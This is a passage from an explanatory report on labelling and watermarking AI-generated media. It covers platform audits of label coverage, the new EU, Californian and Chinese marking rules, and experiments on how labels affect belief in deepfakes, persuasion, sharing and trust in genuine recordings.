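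People can also misread a positive result. If a campaign writes a truthful statement and has Claude translate it, the translation carries Claude's watermark because Claude chose every word. Anthropic explains that no one can tell from the mark whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. An "AI-generated" label on the translated statement would mislead readers about where its content came from.

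### What platforms actually display

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a C2PA record, and posted it on eight platforms with default settings. All eight stripped the record. Only YouTube displayed any notice, which viewers see only if they click through to the video's description.

Larger audits found better but still patchy results. In autumn 2025 Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

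Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved.

These percentages depend heavily on which tools the auditors used. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* points out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item from OpenAI's models. The items they failed to label therefore all came from Google's and Meta's tools. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA records to output from its meta.ai site. Yet Meta sits on the standard's steering committee, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) cites Meta's 2024 statement that photorealistic images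 from Meta AI carried invisible watermarks and metadata.

AI Forensics, a European research group, examined posts by other people. Among search results that the researchers identified as containing AI imagery, about half on TikTok had a label, compared with 23% on Instagram, where the sample was only 13 posts. These samples are closer to what users encounter, but they leave out any fakes the researchers didn't recognize.

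These results probably overstate how much hostile material gets labelled, because Indicator's auditors used well-known generators from companies that had promised to mark their output. The audits also counted posts, not views, so an unlabelled fake with ten million viewers counts the same as one with ten.

Coverage may have risen since March. The Washington Times (2026) reports that YouTube began to detect and label AI use in videos automatically in May 2026. Uploaders can change a label they think is wrong, unless YouTube's own tools made the video or its metadata shows that it is fully AI-generated. The person who posted the bribe video without metadata might therefore be able to remove the label, although YouTube reserves the right in some cases to apply one that uploaders can't remove.

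### What the law now requires

Marking was largely voluntary in the West until 2 August 2026, when rules in the European Union and California took effect. According to Silicon Canals, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to build machine-readable marks into their output, and requires people who use those systems professionally to visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* notes that the text rule doesn't apply after genuine, documented human review under someone with legal responsibility for the publication. This exception is wide enough that an openly run propaganda site with an editor could qualify.

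Providers had until 2 December 2026 to make older models comply with the marking rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply, and about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, had signed it by August. Google announced in July that it was signing, in Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026).

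California's AI Transparency Act applies first to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must attach machine-readable marks, in many cases add visible ones, and offer a detection tool. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that duties for large platforms, sites that host AI models and makers of recording devices will follow in 2027 and 2028, and that only state authorities can enforce the law. China's rules took effect earlier, in September 2025, and go further. They require platforms to review and label AI content, including material from other companies' tools, and require generators to add both visible labels and hidden metadata.

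The first evidence shows poor compliance. Indicator interprets both the European and Californian laws as requiring public detectors. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS analysed 13 companies for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven had no dedicated public detector, Compliance Week reports. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

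## What labels do to belief, persuasion and sharing

After a platform identifies and labels the bribe video, the label still has to change viewers' minds. In experiments, labels usually lower belief in fake images and videos, but only modestly, and they have less effect on persuasion and sharing. They also change how people judge true claims, genuine recordings and unlabelled items.

### Belief in a labelled fake

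Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested labels on misleading AI images that had circulated online, including one of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one post, with or without a label. They rated how likely they were to share it, answered unrelated questions for a while, and then rated how strongly they believed the post's claim.

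In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (SD). If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the label was more sceptical than about 56% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Labels that hinted at deception tended to lower belief more. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 SD and "False" by 0.23 SD, although the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance.

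In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 SD, compared with 0.14 SD in the first. The extra warning probably explains only part of this difference, because the two experiments used different wording and a different set of posts. Within the second experiment, mentioning AI and warning of misleading content each lowered belief, but the researchers found no sign that either increased the other's effect.

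In a German experiment from April 2025, labelling images "Misleading" reduced belief in them about as much as labelling them "AI-generated". Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts each, half with AI-made or AI-altered images and half with genuine news photographs. Participants judged whether the event in each picture had really happened. The "AI-generated" label lowered these ratings by 0.27 SD and the "Misleading" label by 0.28 SD. The text under both labels mentioned AI, which may explain why their effects were similar.

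For *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge whether the claims in social media posts were true. Without labels, participants rejected 82.1% of the false claims illustrated with AI images. The groups that saw labels, including one shown deliberate labelling errors, rejected 84.9%. That is only 28 more correct answers per 1,000, but participants knew they were looking for false claims and caught most of them even without labels.

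Labels probably have less effect in a real feed than in experiments. Some participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study said they had not noticed the label at first, even though they had only one post to look at.

### Persuasion

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third nothing about the author. The arguments moved views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels made no significant difference to this shift, although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it.

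The experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect from the label. Support rose by 0.11 points more in the AI-label group than in the unlabelled group, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label could therefore have reduced the persuasive effect by about a fifth, but probably no more.

However, these messages were unlike disinformation because the researchers corrected factual errors and chose issues on which few people have firm views. They also described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some people's distrust of AI.

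In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but it had no significant effect on support for the policy, the measure of persuasion.

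The choice of outcome therefore explains part of the apparent conflict between Wittenberg and colleagues' results and those of Gallegos and colleagues. The medium probably matters too, because a picture of an arrest is evidence only if it is a real photograph, while the quality of an argument for basic income doesn't depend on who wrote it. Wording may explain why Gallegos and colleagues found no effect even on accuracy ratings, since their label described the model as an expert and the British notice did not.

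The bribe video is more like the picture than the argument, because a viewer who accepts that AI made it no longer has a reason to believe the confession.

### Continued influence

Many people still rely on a video after learning that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, using a scenario very close to the running example. In their second experiment, participants watched what appeared to be secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting he had taken a bribe. Some saw the original performance by an actor, and others saw a deepfake with a different actor's face.

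Before the video, participants saw either no warning, a generic warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video had been flagged as a deepfake. A control group watched a version in which background noise covered the incriminating words. The table shows how many people judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Warning | Deepfake | Genuine video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
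| Generic | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% |

The figure was 10.4% in the control group, so the unflagged deepfake added 76.1 percentage points. The specific warning removed 39.4 of those points, about half. Disbelief in the warning does not explain the rest. Among the 47 people who saw either warning before the deepfake and accepted that the video was fake, 44.7% still relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty.

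These groups were small. Only 34 people saw the deepfake after a specific warning, so the 47.1% has a margin of error from roughly 30% to 65%. But Clark and Lewandowsky got a similar result with a video in which a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. A specific warning lowered the share of viewers convinced by the video from 87.5% to 56.0%. In their first experiment, people who saw the flagged bribe video also rated Carter less suitable for public office than the control group did.

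The objection that the scenario was fictional is harder to dismiss. Carter existed only in the story, and participants knew almost nothing else about him. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot, as they would in a film, even though the warning had discredited it as evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky cannot rule this out, although participants' written explanations showed no sign of such confusion. Voters judging a real candidate could also consider her denial, her record and news coverage.

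Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, also used a fictional case but tested much larger groups. In each of two experiments, 1,250 British participants read about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. Warning viewers that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was likely to be false lowered their ratings of the politician's guilt, but they still rated him guiltier than people who saw no video did.

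In the second experiment, the researchers also tried to discredit the witness with a voiceover that mentioned her past fraud convictions. This lowered guilt ratings too, but the warning then lowered them by less than it did when the voiceover introduced her as a respected doctor. Together, the warning and the voiceover about her convictions removed only about half of the video's effect.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep relying on the accusation because they have no other explanation of who was driving. They propose testing warnings that also explain why someone might have made the fake video. Their warning appeared alone on screen for at least five seconds before the video, so a small label beside a clip in a feed would probably have less effect.

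### Sharing

People may still share a post when they believe it less, as the weak correlation in Bashardoust and colleagues' experiment suggested. The "AI-generated" label changed people's stated willingness to share by −0.04 SD in Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment and by −0.07 SD in their second, both within the range of chance. The three labels in the first experiment that did not mention AI ("Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False") all made people less willing to share. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that people also choose posts for their entertainment value or personal relevance, which an AI label may not change.

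Other experiments did find that AI labels reduce willingness to share. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports this effect for political news posts with AI images, in two experiments with 11,044 people. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found the same effect for news headlines in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. Adding detail to a label may make little difference. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants rated more detailed labels as more transparent but were no less willing to engage with the images.

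All of these figures are based on what people said they would do. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study of actual behaviour, which found that warning labels on Twitter had no overall effect on how users interacted with posts, though warnings that explained the problem well or gave context could reduce interaction. Viewers have more reason to heed these misinformation warnings than a neutral note about AI, so the study gives little reason to expect process labels to slow the bribe video's spread.

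### True claims and genuine recordings

Lawmakers often treat the use of AI as a sign that content is misleading, as Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* observes. Viewers seem to do the same. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, people in the groups with labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels, though the difference was only just significant. The researchers found too few true posts with AI images, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false ones.

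*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found lower belief in true claims. Altay and Gilardi found that people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed AI had written them entirely. Labels would therefore reduce belief in an accurate leaflet from a campaign that openly used AI to illustrate it, without affecting propagandists who avoid the label.

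Lin and Zhang (2026) found, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, that labelling posts as AI-generated made accurate posts less credible and false ones more credible. They showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Half were accurate and half repeated debunked rumours. The label was a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

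Lin and Zhang suggest that readers took the notice as a sign of machine objectivity, and that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in the West. The choice of posts could also explain the result. The researchers had picked accurate posts that people in a pretest found believable and false ones that they did not. If the notice made readers less sure of their own judgement, it would have pulled both sets of ratings towards the middle. The study used only eight posts and the image experiments found no similar result, so it is too early to conclude that AI labels generally help false claims.

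A wrong label can also discredit genuine evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribe experiment, flagging the genuine video as a deepfake reduced the share of participants who judged Carter guilty because of it from 89.7% to 65.8%. This result is relevant to the liar's dividend, but it does not show how well a politician's own denial would work, because participants saw a neutral-looking notice instead of a denial. The effect may depend on the video. For the influencer's genuine confession, the share fell only from 83.3% to 78.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of about 60.

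Even the generic warning lowered guilt ratings for the genuine bribe video, although it did not make people significantly more likely to call the video a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against generic warnings. A public campaign reminding voters that deepfakes exist could make a real confession less damaging, even if nobody claims it is fake.

### What happens to items without a label

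Viewers who get used to seeing labels on AI images may take a missing label as a sign that an image is real, which is called the implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for it by labelling only three of the six AI images that each person in the labelled groups saw. Ratings of the unlabelled images rose by 0.057 SD, about a fifth the size of the 0.27 SD drop that labels caused in ratings of the labelled images.

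Since platforms miss many fakes, a small gain for each unlabelled one could outweigh the benefit of the labels. Let *c* be coverage, the share of fakes that carry a label. If every labelled fake loses 0.27 SD of belief and every unlabelled fake gains 0.057 SD, average belief in fakes falls only when

0.27*c* > 0.057(1 − *c*), which means *c* > 0.057/0.327, or about 17%.

Labels would thus have to reach slightly more than one fake in six to lower average belief. Average belief would fall by 0.05 SD at the 33% coverage that Indicator measured across five platforms in 2025, but rise by 0.01 SD at the 14% it found on Instagram in 2026. Coverage of hostile fakes is probably lower than either figure.

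The calculation assumes that all fakes are equally harmful and equally widely seen. It also assumes that the gain in belief for unlabelled fakes stays the same however rare labels are, but the experiment measured that gain only when half of the AI images had labels. If the gain instead shrank in proportion to the number of labels, labelling would lower average belief in fakes whatever share of them had labels.

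It is also uncertain whether unlabelled fakes gained anything. Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed genuine photographs and unlabelled AI images separately. Ratings of the photographs rose by a significant 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, while ratings of the AI images rose by 0.011, which was not significant. The study was too small to establish a difference between the two increases. If 0.011 is the right figure for fakes, the break-even coverage drops to about 11%. If only genuine photographs gain, there is no break-even point, and the effect is a benefit because people trust real pictures more.

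That benefit depends on what the photograph is used to prove. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, people who saw labels on AI images were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, including old or cropped photographs presented as something else. The Rachael Maskell video is this kind of falsehood. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that viewers either took the missing label as a sign of truth or were too focused on spotting AI to consider older kinds of deception.

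One possible remedy is to label genuine items as well. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which fact-checking labels on some false news headlines made the unlabelled ones more believable. Adding a "Verified" label to other headlines removed this effect, presumably because readers no longer took a missing label to mean that someone had checked the item. For photographs and video, a provenance record from the camera could support a similar label, although it would authenticate only the recording, not the caption.
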